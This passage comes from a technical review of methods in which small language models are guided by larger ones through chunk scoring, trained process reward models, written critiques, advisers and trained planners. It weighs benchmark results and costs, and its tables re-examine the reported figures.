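As in other guided search, the small model then continues from the best candidate. The large model never writes any of the solution.

Chegini and Feizi test two ways of choosing. The likelihood rule picks the chunk with the highest ℓ under the large model. The contrastive rule first subtracts the small model's own ℓ, so it favours chunks that the large model makes more probable than the small one does. In the pencil problem, three chunks of equal length might follow step two (the numbers are invented):

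| Chunk begins | Large model | Small model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Now we need to find how many pencils…" | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| "144 − 105 = 39 pencils are left…" | −0.35 | −0.90 | +0.55 |
| "144 − 105 = 49 pencils are left…" | −1.40 | −0.70 | −0.70 |

The likelihood rule picks the first chunk, which is safe but makes no progress. The contrastive rule picks the second, because the large model gives the correct subtraction much more probability than the small model does. Both rules reject the wrong subtraction. With the two smaller executors, the contrastive rule was 2 to 3 points more accurate on average.

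The subtraction comes from *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which applied it to each token to improve open-ended text such as stories. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (2024) had already ranked chunks by a similar difference between a fine-tuned model and its original version. The implicit PRM of Yuan and colleagues also compares a fine-tuned model with its original. Chegini and Feizi replace the fine-tuned model with a larger general one, so their method needs no training.

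The chunks must have equal length because averaging does not remove the effect of length. Suppose a step contains one uncertain token with a log-probability of −2, and every other token has −0.05. The average is about −0.25 for a step of 10 tokens and −0.10 for a step of 40. The longer step scores better only because it has more predictable tokens. When Chegini and Feizi scored the natural steps of small-model solutions, longer steps received higher averages on all three benchmarks they checked. A trained PRM gives each step a learned score, so it can work with natural steps.

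### Comparison with a trained PRM

Chegini and Feizi used Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM as the trained critic in their comparison, where it guides the executor step by step. They set the chunk length so that both methods scored candidates about equally often per solution. The results below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B as executor and Qwen2.5-32B as the larger model, with 32 candidates at each point. Minerva Math contains university-level problems in mathematics and science, and AMC23 is a set of 40 contest problems.

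| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 55.6% | 52.8% | 19.1% | 27.5% |
| Majority of 32 | 79.7% | 63.0% | 26.1% | 34.2% |
| Trained PRM | 92.3% | 69.8% | 32.4% | 43.3% |
| Likelihood rule | 90.4% | 68.2% | 36.0% | 43.3% |
| Contrastive rule | 92.5% | 69.6% | 39.0% | 46.7% |
| Larger model alone | 94.8% | 78.0% | 50.0% | 52.5% |

The contrastive rule and the PRM performed about equally on GSM8K and MATH-500, differing by about three problems on the first and one on the second. On Minerva Math, the contrastive rule solved 18 more of the 272 problems. If anything, the comparison favors the PRM, which is more than twice the size of the untrained scorer. Its solutions were also longer, averaging 311 tokens with eight candidates on GSM8K, compared with 173 for the contrastive rule, so the PRM used roughly four times as much compute for scoring.

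The contrastive rule's lead was usually larger when a 1-billion-parameter Llama was the executor and a 70-billion-parameter Llama was the scorer. On GSM8K, the rule reached 83.9% and the PRM 77.3%. The PRM was developed with Qwen models, so it may be less reliable on Llama's solutions, just as earlier critics did worse on an unfamiliar executor.

The trained PRM did better than the contrastive rule when the executor was stronger. With 16 candidates, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 65.2% over five benchmarks under the PRM and 63.7% under the contrastive rule, which used Qwen2.5-72B as the larger model. On GSM8K, the PRM led by 95.5% to 91.7%, and the contrastive rule was no better than a vote. Chegini and Feizi suggest that the two models' probabilities are less useful for identifying the better chunk when the models are closer in ability. This comparison is also the fairest test of training, because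 both scorers have 72 billion parameters. But the PRM comes from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, so its lead may not be entirely due to its training as a critic.

### Why the same scores fail on finished answers

Most of the benefit disappeared when the large model chose among finished solutions by the average log-probability it assigned them. On MATH-500 with the 1.5B executor, this method's accuracy fell from 55.8% with 8 solutions to 52.6% with 32, while voting's rose from 56.6% to 63.0%. Chegini and Feizi attribute this to scoring too late, when every solution may already be wrong and choosing among them can't correct the errors.

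That cannot be the main reason here. At least one of the 32 solutions was right for 83.8% of the problems, so a right answer was usually available, but the score failed to pick it out.

Averaging over a long text is a more likely cause. Suppose the large model gives a wrong number a log-probability 3 lower than the right one. This lowers the average by 0.15 in a chunk of 20 tokens, but by only 0.006 in a solution of 500. The tokens after the mistake may follow from it and so still get high probabilities. Finished solutions also differ in length, which brings back the bias that fixed-length chunks avoid. Drawing more samples then makes it more likely that a wrong but fluent solution gets the highest score.

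The experiments with chunk length fit this explanation. Accuracy was generally stable for chunks of 10 to 20 tokens, lower at 100, and much lower when a chunk could hold the whole solution. But the timing of the choice also matters. With the Llama executor and 8 candidates on GSM8K, the contrastive rule reached 71.3%. A perfect critic choosing among 8 independent finished solutions would have reached only 70.5%, the share of problems with at least one right answer among them.

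### The larger model alone

The last row of the comparison is a serious problem for the method because the 32B model, answering once, beat every guided version of the 1.5B executor. It scored 94.8% against 92.5% on GSM8K and 50.0% against 39.0% on Minerva Math.

The large model also uses less compute when it answers by itself. On GSM8K, it writes 164 tokens per problem. To guide the executor with 8 candidates, it has to read about 1,400 tokens per problem, and the guided executor scores 85.7%. Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, so guidance takes over eight times as much compute for a worse result, and about four times that with 32 candidates. The difference in waiting time is smaller because a model can read many tokens at once but must write them one after another. Guided search with the PRM has the same problem, since a 72B model must read about 2,500 tokens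 per problem for an accuracy of 86.0%.

Speculative decoding is an existing way to combine a small and a large model without losing accuracy. The small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, accepting each with probability min(1, p_large/p_small) and replacing the first one it rejects. The output has exactly the same probability distribution as text from the large model alone, but is usually generated faster. Chegini and Feizi describe speculative decoding as related to their method but did not compare the two.

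Guidance looks better with the 7B executor. The contrastive rule averaged 63.7%, close to the 72B model's 64.1% alone, and on MATH-500 the guided executor scored 81.8% to the larger model's 80.6%. The trained PRM averaged 65.2%, so only the trained critic raised the pair's average above that of a single answer from the larger model. Some of the compute used for guidance could also have gone to voting over several of the larger model's answers.

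Chegini and Feizi's result is therefore better evidence about critics than about how to deploy a small model. It shows that guided search can work without a PRM when the executor is weak and a much stronger general model scores its chunks. All the models date from 2024, none is a reasoning model, and the tests cover only mathematical and quantitative problems. The models in each pair also come from the same family and divide text into tokens in the same way, which makes their scores easy to compare. Gorbett and Jana's results give some reason to try pairs from different families. On MMLU, models in such pairs caught each other's errors well even when they were the same size, but on GSM8K the signal was weak for every pairing.

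## Experiments with written criticism from a prompted model

Unlike a probability score, written criticism can show the executor what to change, and any general model will write it when prompted. Prompted systems for olympiad proofs use the same loop of criticism and revision, with many more checks. The loop can fail when the critic objects to a correct answer or the executor ignores a valid objection.

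### Self-criticism

In the simplest version, the executor criticises itself. Two methods from 2023 made this popular. In Self-Refine, a model answers, comments on its own answer and rewrites it, often several times. In Reflexion, a model that has failed a task writes a short reflection on what went wrong and reads it before the next attempt. Both papers reported large gains without any training.

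Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that much of the reported improvement came from how researchers had set up the experiments. Reflexion used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a model could not change an answer that was already right. With this stopping rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Without it, two rounds of self-criticism lowered the scores to 74.7% and 41.8%. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K. On that benchmark, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

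Self-Refine had a different problem. Its feedback prompt explained the task better than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues reran one of its writing tasks, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first answer scored 81.8%, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1%.

They also tested debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 wrote nine responses per problem and reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

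*Beyond Output Critique* (2026) presents a later method that beat both Self-Refine and Reflexion on five reasoning benchmarks after one round, but the paper reports that small models still often changed correct answers to incorrect ones.

### Newer models revising their own answers

Models from 2025 and 2026 do less damage when they revise, but they also have fewer mistakes to correct. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses this trade-off as a formula:

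change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) · *r* − *a* · *h*

Here *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, *r* is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *h* is the share of right answers that it spoils. On GSM8K, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B started at 79.5%, repaired 48.1% of its wrong answers and spoiled 4.2% of its right ones, for a gain of 6.5 points. A model with the same two rates would break even at a starting accuracy of about 92% and lose 1.6 points at 95%. A strong executor therefore has to spoil very few of its right answers to gain from revision.

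Zhang tested 29 open models, including several reasoning models, on three benchmarks. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark. On GSM8K, Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 correct ones wrong, although a tight token limit had cut off about half of its first attempts.

Some of the largest gains probably have little to do with reasoning. In Zhang's experiments, revision raised Llama-3.1-8B from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K. That starting score is suspiciously low for a model that correctly answers more than half of the much harder MATH problems. The grading program may have failed to find an answer in many of the first attempts. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured this effect in other models by separating changes of answer from changes in whether the program could read the answer. Across 12 combinations of model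 and task where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, changes in readability generally accounted for more of the change in accuracy than changes of answer did. In tests of two very large models, accuracy rose by as much as 27.5 points, but answers that were readable both times showed no net improvement. Neither paper tests whether this explains the Llama result.

Self-criticism helps when an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a long formula. Such values are hard to find but quick to check. With self-criticism, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. No model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles.

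On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected a wrong answer on 10.6% of questions and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 9.3%, which raised its score from 34.2% to 35.4%. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with voting at equal compute, so even the large gains may not show that criticism is the best use of the extra tokens.

The main difficulty in revising an answer is finding what is wrong with it. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides checklists of about ten criteria each for 1,000 problems in fields from mathematics to law. Over five turns of unaided revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the prompt listed the criteria that an answer had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. Those criteria came from the answer key and often name the missing content, so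 this result is an upper limit on what a critic could achieve. It suggests that large models can correct their answers when the prompt identifies what to correct. None of these experiments covers the leading models of late 2026, which may be better at finding their own mistakes.

### Verbal Process Supervision

If the executor can't find its own mistakes, a second model might. Chen (2026), in *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, makes an especially strong claim for this approach. The method, Verbal Process Supervision, works as follows:

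1. The executor writes a solution.
2. The critic labels each step as correct, partially correct or incorrect. It describes the problem with a partially correct step and gives "a targeted correction" for an incorrect one.
3. If the critic finds no fault, the loop ends. Otherwise the executor rewrites the solution with its previous attempt and the criticism in view, keeping the steps marked correct.
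4. The loop repeats up to a fixed limit, which Chen varied from one round to four.

For the pencil solution, the critic might approve the first two steps and write that 144 − 105 is 39. The executor then only has to double 39.

Chen reports that GPT-5.4 reached 94.9% on GPQA Diamond when the same model served as executor at low reasoning effort and as critic at high effort, and that criticism raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by up to 63.3 points. Step-by-step criticism also beat criticism of the final answer alone by 8.5 to 12.1 points, so Chen concludes that criticism works because of its step-by-step detail.

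The full results are much less favourable. The table gives the eleven settings for which Chen lists the executor's own score. The last column shows the best result across the four round limits. The code problems are competitive programming tasks from LiveCodeBench.

| Benchmark | Executor | Critic | Executor alone | Critic alone | With criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, low effort | GPT-5.4, high effort | 92.8% | 92.8% | 94.9% |
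| GPQA Diamond | Nemotron-3-Super | GLM-5.1 | 79.2% | 86.2% | 61.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 4 31B | 71.5% | 84.3% | 73.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | 71.5% | 80.1% | 72.2% |
| AIME 2025 | GPT-5.4 Nano, low effort | GPT-5.4 Nano, high effort | 26.7% | 26.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Nemotron-3-Super | GLM-5.1 | 90.2% | 92.7% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025 | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 4 31B | 11.7% | 89.2% | 70.0% |
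| AIME 2025 | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | 11.7% | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| Code | Nemotron-3-Super | GLM-5.1 | 78.9% | 77.8% | 15.4% |
| Code | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 4 31B | 70.0% | 80.0% | 36.3% |
| Code | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | 70.0% | 60.0% | 41.2% |

The executor with criticism scored higher than the executor alone in six settings and lower in five, by up to 63.5 points. (These counts come from the paper's listed scores; its text reverses them.) In all nine settings that pair two different models, the critic alone scored higher than the pair, so a user who can run the critic would get more right answers by giving it the problem directly.

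The largest gains also depend on baselines that can't be right. If GPT-5.4 Nano answers correctly 26.7% of the time, the expected share of problems with at least one right answer among five samples is at most

1 − (1 − 0.267)^5 ≈ 79%

This maximum assumes that every problem is equally hard for the model, and any variation in difficulty lowers it. A vote should score even lower, yet the paper reports 88.9% for a five-sample vote by the same executor. The two scores must come from different conditions, such as different token limits or ways of extracting the answer. Measured against the vote, the gain is 1.1 points instead of 63.

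Other baselines have similar problems. A single run on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 can only score a multiple of 3.33%. Every AIME result with criticism fits this, but most of the scores for models working alone do not. Chen may have averaged those scores over several runs or taken them from elsewhere. GPT-5.4 also has exactly the same GPQA score at low and high effort, which is odd. If 92.8% is the high-effort score, the low-effort executor's own accuracy is unknown, and so is the gain from criticism.

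A mismatch of this kind could also explain the losses on code. Nemotron scored 78.9% alone and 11.0% after one round of criticism. Chen attributes the losses to critics reading programs without running them, and so missing errors that appear at runtime. This would explain why criticism didn't improve the score, but it is unlikely to explain a drop of 68 points.

The comparison with voting is more informative. With its best round limit, Verbal Process Supervision scored 94.9% on GPQA Diamond, against 89.9% for a five-sample vote, a difference of ten questions. With GPT-5.4 Mini on code, it scored 50.0% against the vote's 41.7%. At four rounds it used 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens as the vote. But Chen chose the round limit that scored best on the test problems and ran each setting only once. With a single round, criticism did worse than the vote on all three benchmarks. In nine of eleven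 settings, accuracy fell at least once as the round limit rose.

The comparison with outcome-only criticism does not isolate the effect of step-by-step detail either. Chen's version of Reflexion showed the critic only the final answer and forbade it to mention steps or equations. The step-by-step critic read the whole solution and could supply corrections. In the paper's example, an executor has counted one case twice, and the critic identifies the step and adds "Subtract 1." The executor can follow that instruction without understanding the mistake. A fairer test would let both critics read the reasoning but forbid them to correct it.

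Chen also reports a correlation of 0.90 between the capability gap (the critic's score minus the executor's) and the gain from criticism. However, the correlation across the eleven pairs listed in the paper is 0.64, and it falls to 0.39 without the three AIME settings that have very low baselines. The paper is therefore weak evidence that a stronger critic helps more.

### Weaker critics

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* tests whether a critic needs to be stronger than the model it criticises. Qwen3-8B solved 43 of 60 AIME problems (71.67%) on its first attempt, and Qwen3-1.7B solved 40.00%. After the larger model revised its answers using the smaller model's criticism, it solved 45 (75.00%). The experiment has no control in which Qwen3-8B criticises itself or rereads its answer, so the gain of two problems may not be due to the critic.

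The gains look larger when the model gets sixteen attempts at each question and one right attempt counts as success. By that measure, criticism from a 3.8-billion-parameter model raised Phi-4-14B from 83.8% to 90.4% on GPQA Diamond. But each revised attempt takes two answers and a critique, so it is fairer to compare eight revised attempts with sixteen plain ones. In that comparison, the revised attempts score higher on GPQA Diamond (86.4% against 83.8%) but lower on AIME (85.0% against 86.7%). A user would still need a way to identify the right attempt.

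The researchers also reused individual critiques across many attempts to see how much the quality of a critique mattered. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy was 92.4% with critiques that had previously turned a wrong answer right and 83.3% with critiques that had turned a right answer wrong, slightly below the accuracy with no criticism. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, even the harmful critiques raised the success rate from 77.8% to 88.0%, compared with 90.8% for ordinary critiques. Most of that gain probably came from the model looking at the instructions a second time.

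The same paper uses weak criticism for training, through a method called on-policy critique distillation. The method keeps critiques that lead to a correct revision and pass a relevance check. It then trains the executor, without showing it the critique, to give each token the probability it would give after reading the critique. On 121 held-out science questions, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% during training but finished at 39.3%. The method needs known answers to filter the critiques, so the weak critic is not the only source of supervision.

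Weak models can also help by supplying mistakes to learn from. In *CritICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) collected wrong solutions from small Qwen models, had GPT-4o-mini write a critique of each, and put up to five of these examples in a larger model's prompt. The larger model answers once, with no critic reviewing its answer. Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 43.4% with the critiques, 43.2% with a seven-sample vote and 40.5% with five fixed correct examples. (The paper prints 49.8% and 49.5% for the first two, which don't match its individual scores.) The method roughly matched the vote while using fewer tokens (3,768 per question on MATH, against 5,440). However, the small models contributed only the errors, and the critiques came from a capable general model.

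### Feedback from tools and answer keys

A critic can also be useful because it has information that the executor lacks. For example, running a program can reveal an error that neither model would notice by reading the code. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Google DeepMind's Klissarov, Cook and colleagues argue that a good critic needs such information more than it needs superior ability. Their critic can be a copy of the executor that also sees a reference solution or the results of hidden tests. It is meant to give hints without revealing the answer, and a check that combined text search with a model's review found leaks in only 0.3% of cases.

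Even so, the executors made limited use of the hints. GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models solved more problems over several turns of feedback but left many unsolved. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated its wrong answer after receiving a precise correction to its algebra.

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same resistance with a critic that had access to the correct answers. GPT-4.1 mini was given the answer key, and a worked solution where one existed, and commented on each wrong attempt. The model solving the problems had up to ten attempts. On AIME 2024, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% with these comments and about 47% when it was told only that its answer was wrong, so the comments' content added eight correct answers out of 30 problems. Some of that gain may come from copying, because a filter removed the final answer from the comments but left the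 intermediate steps.

Jiang and colleagues also estimated the accuracy each executor would reach if it made full use of the feedback. On AIME, even the best models scored 15 to 25 points below that level. The test was also generous because the loop stopped as soon as an answer was right, so feedback could never make a correct answer wrong.

More detailed feedback doesn't always help. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking reached its best success rate on planning tasks, 68%, when the feedback included suggestions. With a different prompt, its success rate fell as the feedback became more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini both peaked at 18%, and trying again from where they had stopped was enough to reach that score.

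Training the executor to use feedback may be a better remedy than improving the critic. Klissarov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to conversations about mathematics in which the critic saw the reference solution, and they rewarded the executor if it eventually reached the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score with feedback on competitive programming problems then rose from 33.3% to 37.0%, although it had trained only on mathematics. After ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers, it scored 32.8%. The researchers also trained a version to predict the critic's comments without seeing the reference solution, and this version became better at correcting itself without outside feedback.

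In programming, running tests gives an executor evidence about its mistakes without a fine-tuned critic. But the hidden tests in these experiments are partly an answer key. A user with a new problem may have only a few tests, and some wrong programs will pass them.

### Critics trained to write feedback

The prompted critics described so far were not trained to write useful comments. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen models to write them. The training used known final answers and no human labels for individual steps.

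In preliminary tests, rewarding the critic when the executor's revised answer was correct produced critics that were too cautious and left wrong answers unchanged. Adding extra reward for repaired mistakes produced critics that pushed for more changes and turned more right answers into wrong ones. The researchers therefore trained the critic in two stages. In the first, it earns a reward when its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key. In the second, it also earns a reward when the revised answer is correct, while the training keeps its verdicts from becoming less accurate.

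The table compares the result with a critic fine-tuned only on written examples. Both critics have 7 billion parameters.

| Executor | Test | Executor alone | Critic trained on examples | Critic after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 45.7% | 51.8% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 75.7% | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 84.6% | 85.6% | 86.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 79.1% | 79.2% | 80.3% |

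The gains are large for the weak executor and small for the two stronger ones, much as they were for critics that only give scores. Extra compute alone does not explain the weak executor's gains. With one answer, one critique and one revision, it reached 58.4% on MATH, while a vote over twelve answers from an executor trained directly with reinforcement learning reached 56.8%. Training the executor to correct itself came close, at 56.5%, and needs no separate critic.

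These results do not show that a prompted critic would have done worse. Xi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models in their Self-Refine comparison, and they did not test a large reasoning model as critic. They directly compared their trained critic with an untrained, prompted critic of the same size on news summaries. The prompted critic raised the average score by 0.25 points and the trained critic by 1.12, but the reward model that graded the summaries had also supplied the training reward.

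Even after training, the critic had trouble judging which answers were wrong. When the researchers gave the system this information for the 7-billion-parameter executor's MATH answers, accuracy after revision rose from 58.4% to 63.1%, so the critic's mistaken verdicts had lowered accuracy by almost five points.

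## Experiments with plans and advice from a stronger model

Critics comment on work that already contains a mistake, whereas a stronger model can help earlier, by giving the executor a plan or answering a question partway through. Neither requires fine-tuning, but every token the stronger model reads or writes costs more. In some tests, the stronger model would have done better alone for about the same money.

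### One task done three ways

Suppose the task is to write a program that shares jobs among several workers and finishes the jobs in progress before it shuts down. The shutdown is the hard part, because the program has to stop accepting jobs before it waits for the workers. Otherwise, it may lose jobs or never shut down.

Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the manual for a product that lets one Claude model consult another, uses the example of writing code to shut down a job queue and its workers. An executor working alone might write code that hangs in a test and then rewrite it. If a stronger model plans the work, it sets the order of shutdown before the executor writes the code. If the stronger model acts as an adviser, the executor starts work and consults it when it has to choose the order. The manual's sample advice is to close the queue first and then wait for the workers.

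An adviser typically writes 1,400 to 1,800 tokens, according to Anthropic. Of those, 400 to 700 are advice, and the rest is thinking that the executor never sees. The other token counts below are invented. The costs use the prices in *Cost Optimization on the Claude API* (Lehrburger, 2026), which are $10 per million written tokens for the executor, the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5, and $25 for the larger Claude Opus 5.

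| Method | Stronger model writes | Executor writes | Cost of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 0 | 10,000 | $0.10 |
| Plan first | 1,600 | 8,000 | $0.12 |
| Adviser midway | 1,600 | 3,000, then 6,000 | $0.13 |
| Stronger model alone | 8,000 | 0 | $0.20 |

The saving over using the stronger model alone depends on the executor doing most of the writing. In a sample billing record from Anthropic's manual, the adviser writes 1,612 tokens and the executor 531. At the prices above, the adviser's text would cost 4.0 cents and the executor's 0.5 cents. Opus could have written the 531 tokens itself for 1.3 cents, plus the cost of any thinking. Anthropic therefore calls advisers a weak fit for single questions that need no planning.

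### Plans for GPU code

*Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation*, the study of code for graphics processors mentioned at the start, isolates the effect of the plan. Agents usually improve such code over many rounds, and a small difference in an early round affects all the later ones. The researchers therefore froze the programs at each round, varied the plan for the next change, and measured how many of the new versions compiled, passed their tests and ran faster than a baseline. They kept the prompt length constant, so a longer prompt can't explain the gains.

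Plans helped more when both models came from the same family, as when DeepSeek-R1 planned for DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-235B for Qwen3-Coder-30B, perhaps because a model can more easily follow plans from one with similar training. The weak model occasionally outperformed its planner. It followed the plan conservatively and passed more tests, while the strong model sometimes put speed ahead of correctness.

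Adding a separate planning step lowered success when the planner didn't have its usual reports from a debugger, a code analyser and a profiler, which measures how the program uses the hardware. Shuffling the reports, so that the planner read about the wrong program, hurt every model's performance. Replacing the plans with filler text of the same length mainly hurt the weak models, while strong models hardly needed the plans' content.

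So a plan helped when it turned evidence about a particular program into instructions, and it helped most when the executor was too weak to do that itself. But each test covered a single round, so the results don't show how much the advantage would grow over a full run.

### Advisers as a product

Anthropic released its adviser tool in April 2026. One model, the executor, does the whole task and decides when to ask a second model, the adviser, for help. The system then sends the adviser the full transcript, including the instructions and the results of any searches or tests. The adviser cannot use tools. It returns a plan or a correction, and the executor continues the task.

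Rogers's *Advisor* describes a similar tool from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many developers' models. In this tool, the executor writes its own question, and the two models can come from different developers. Rogers advertises large price differences, such as $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5 against $0.15 for GPT-4o Mini, but gives no accuracy figures.

*The advisor strategy* (2026) reports Anthropic's own tests of models it sells. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the small model Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus 4.6 as its adviser. The pair cost 85% less per question than the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 working alone but scored 29% lower, which implies a score of about 58% for Sonnet. Since the adviser couldn't search, the gain must have come from suggestions about where to look, a better reading of what Haiku had found, or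 facts that Opus already knew.

A second comparison from the same announcement is harder to interpret. With Opus as adviser, Sonnet scored 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing software bugs, and cost 11.9% less than Sonnet alone. But Sonnet alone ran with its thinking mode on, while the advised version ran with it off and with extra coding instructions. Some of the saving may therefore come from turning off thinking, and some of the gain from the instructions.

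The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports figures that Anthropic later published for newer models. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, Sonnet 5 asked the larger Fable 5 for advice about once per task and reached about 92% of Fable's own score for 63% of the cost. In another arrangement, Fable split each BrowseComp question into parts and gave them to several copies of Sonnet, which reached 96% of Fable's score for 46% of the cost. Neither comparison includes Sonnet's score without help, so the figures are better evidence of the savings than of the value of the advice.

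### Asking at the right time

Lehrburger ran a small test that includes the missing comparisons. For each of ten invented car-insurance claims, an agent had to approve it, deny it, pass it to a supervisor or refer it to a fraud unit. Lehrburger ran each setting twice. "Effort" controls how much work a model puts into a task.

| Setting | Correct out of 10 | Average cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 7, then 4 | 1.9 cents |
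| Haiku 4.5 with Opus 5 as adviser | 9, then 7 | 11.1 cents |
| Sonnet 5, low effort | 9, then 8 | 5.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5, low effort, with Opus 5 as adviser | 8, then 8 | 6.3 cents |
| Haiku 4.5 collects facts, Sonnet 5 decides | 9, then 9 | 1.9 cents |
| Sonnet 5, medium effort | 10, then 10 | 5.0 cents |
| Opus 5, low effort | 10, then 10 | 12.1 cents |

The adviser improved Haiku's results but not Sonnet's. The executors decided claims correctly when they asked for help, and their errors were in borderline cases that they decided without asking. Lehrburger's explanation is that spotting a hard case takes the same judgment that the executors lack. Models that revise their own answers have a similar problem. Lehrburger suggests using a simple rule to trigger the consultation instead, such as a fraud score within a certain range.

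Haiku with an adviser was also more than twice as expensive as Sonnet alone, although a similar pair had cost 85% less on BrowseComp. The length of the instructions probably explains much of the difference. The agent's instructions and tool descriptions came to about 13,000 tokens, mostly an insurance manual. Processing them with Opus costs 6.5 cents at $5 per million tokens, and a typical reply adds about 4 cents. One consultation therefore costs roughly ten cents, while Sonnet can finish the whole task for five. Haiku's extra cost is close to the cost of one consultation per claim. Sonnet's extra cost suggests only about one consultation for every eight claims.

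Splitting the work cost as little as using Haiku alone. Lehrburger designed the split by hand: five Haiku agents each collected a set of facts, and Sonnet made the decision from their findings and a short list of rules. This setup wrongly denied the same claim both times. The driver was the policyholder's son, who lived at home, and the list left out the manual's exception that covered him. With only ten claims, a difference of one or two between settings could easily be chance. Lehrburger recommends about fifty cases and at least five runs before acting on such results.

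Timing also seemed to matter in Anthropic's larger internal tests. Reminding Haiku to consult the adviser when it had not yet done so raised its pass rate by about 7 points. The same reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly hurt Opus. On tasks where executors normally first asked for advice at their seventh turn or later, a reminder before the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. The adviser had little to read that early, and the early call could take the place of a better-timed one.

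Requiring Haiku to consult the adviser before its first edit raised its pass rate on coding by about 7.5 points, but similar instructions lowered accuracy on web research by about 4 points. Longer advice didn't seem to help. On a hard reasoning benchmark, Anthropic capped the adviser at 2,048 tokens, which cut its average output to about a seventh with no detectable loss of accuracy, though the test had only 40 problems per setting.

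### Planners trained for the job

A small model can also learn to guide another model, usually through reinforcement learning that rewards the small model when the other model's final answer is right. Three projects report large gains from this, but only one compared its trained planner with a strong untrained one.

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to advise GPT-4o mini. They compared the pair with GPT-4o mini alone and with a program that searches for the best fixed prompt. The biggest gains were on tasks with hidden preferences. In one, each named user wanted reviews of a certain length, which the prompt did not state. GPT-4o mini scored 0.96 out of 1 with the trained adviser, while the other two methods scored about 0.47. Training helped here by supplying missing information, which a strong untrained adviser would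 also have lacked.

The gains in reasoning are less convincing. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 62% to 65%, but the adviser in that test commented on a first attempt, which makes it a critic. On tax calculations, accuracy rose from 56% to 72% according to the paper's results table, or to 64% according to its introduction. The test had 25 problems, so the gain is either four problems or two. Asawa and colleagues noticed that the executor often copied the adviser's text word for word. In those cases the adviser was partly doing the task itself, so the natural comparison would be the trained adviser answering alone.

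*EXECTUNE* (Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues, 2026) trains the planner to write plans that a particular executor can carry out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first writes a plan for each training problem, the executor tries it, and Sonnet revises the plan if the answer is wrong. The planner, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, learns to imitate the plans that worked. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for well-formed plans that lead to right answers, and penalises plans that make the executor do worse than it would alone. A judge model checks that a plan does not contain the final answer.

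The executor was Claude 3.5 Haiku for mathematics (GSM8K) and the older Claude 3 Haiku for programming (HumanEval).

| Setting | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Small planner answering alone, untrained | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Executor with untrained small planner | 73.5% | 79.3% |
| Executor with trained small planner | 93.6% | 91.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 90.9% | 84.2% |

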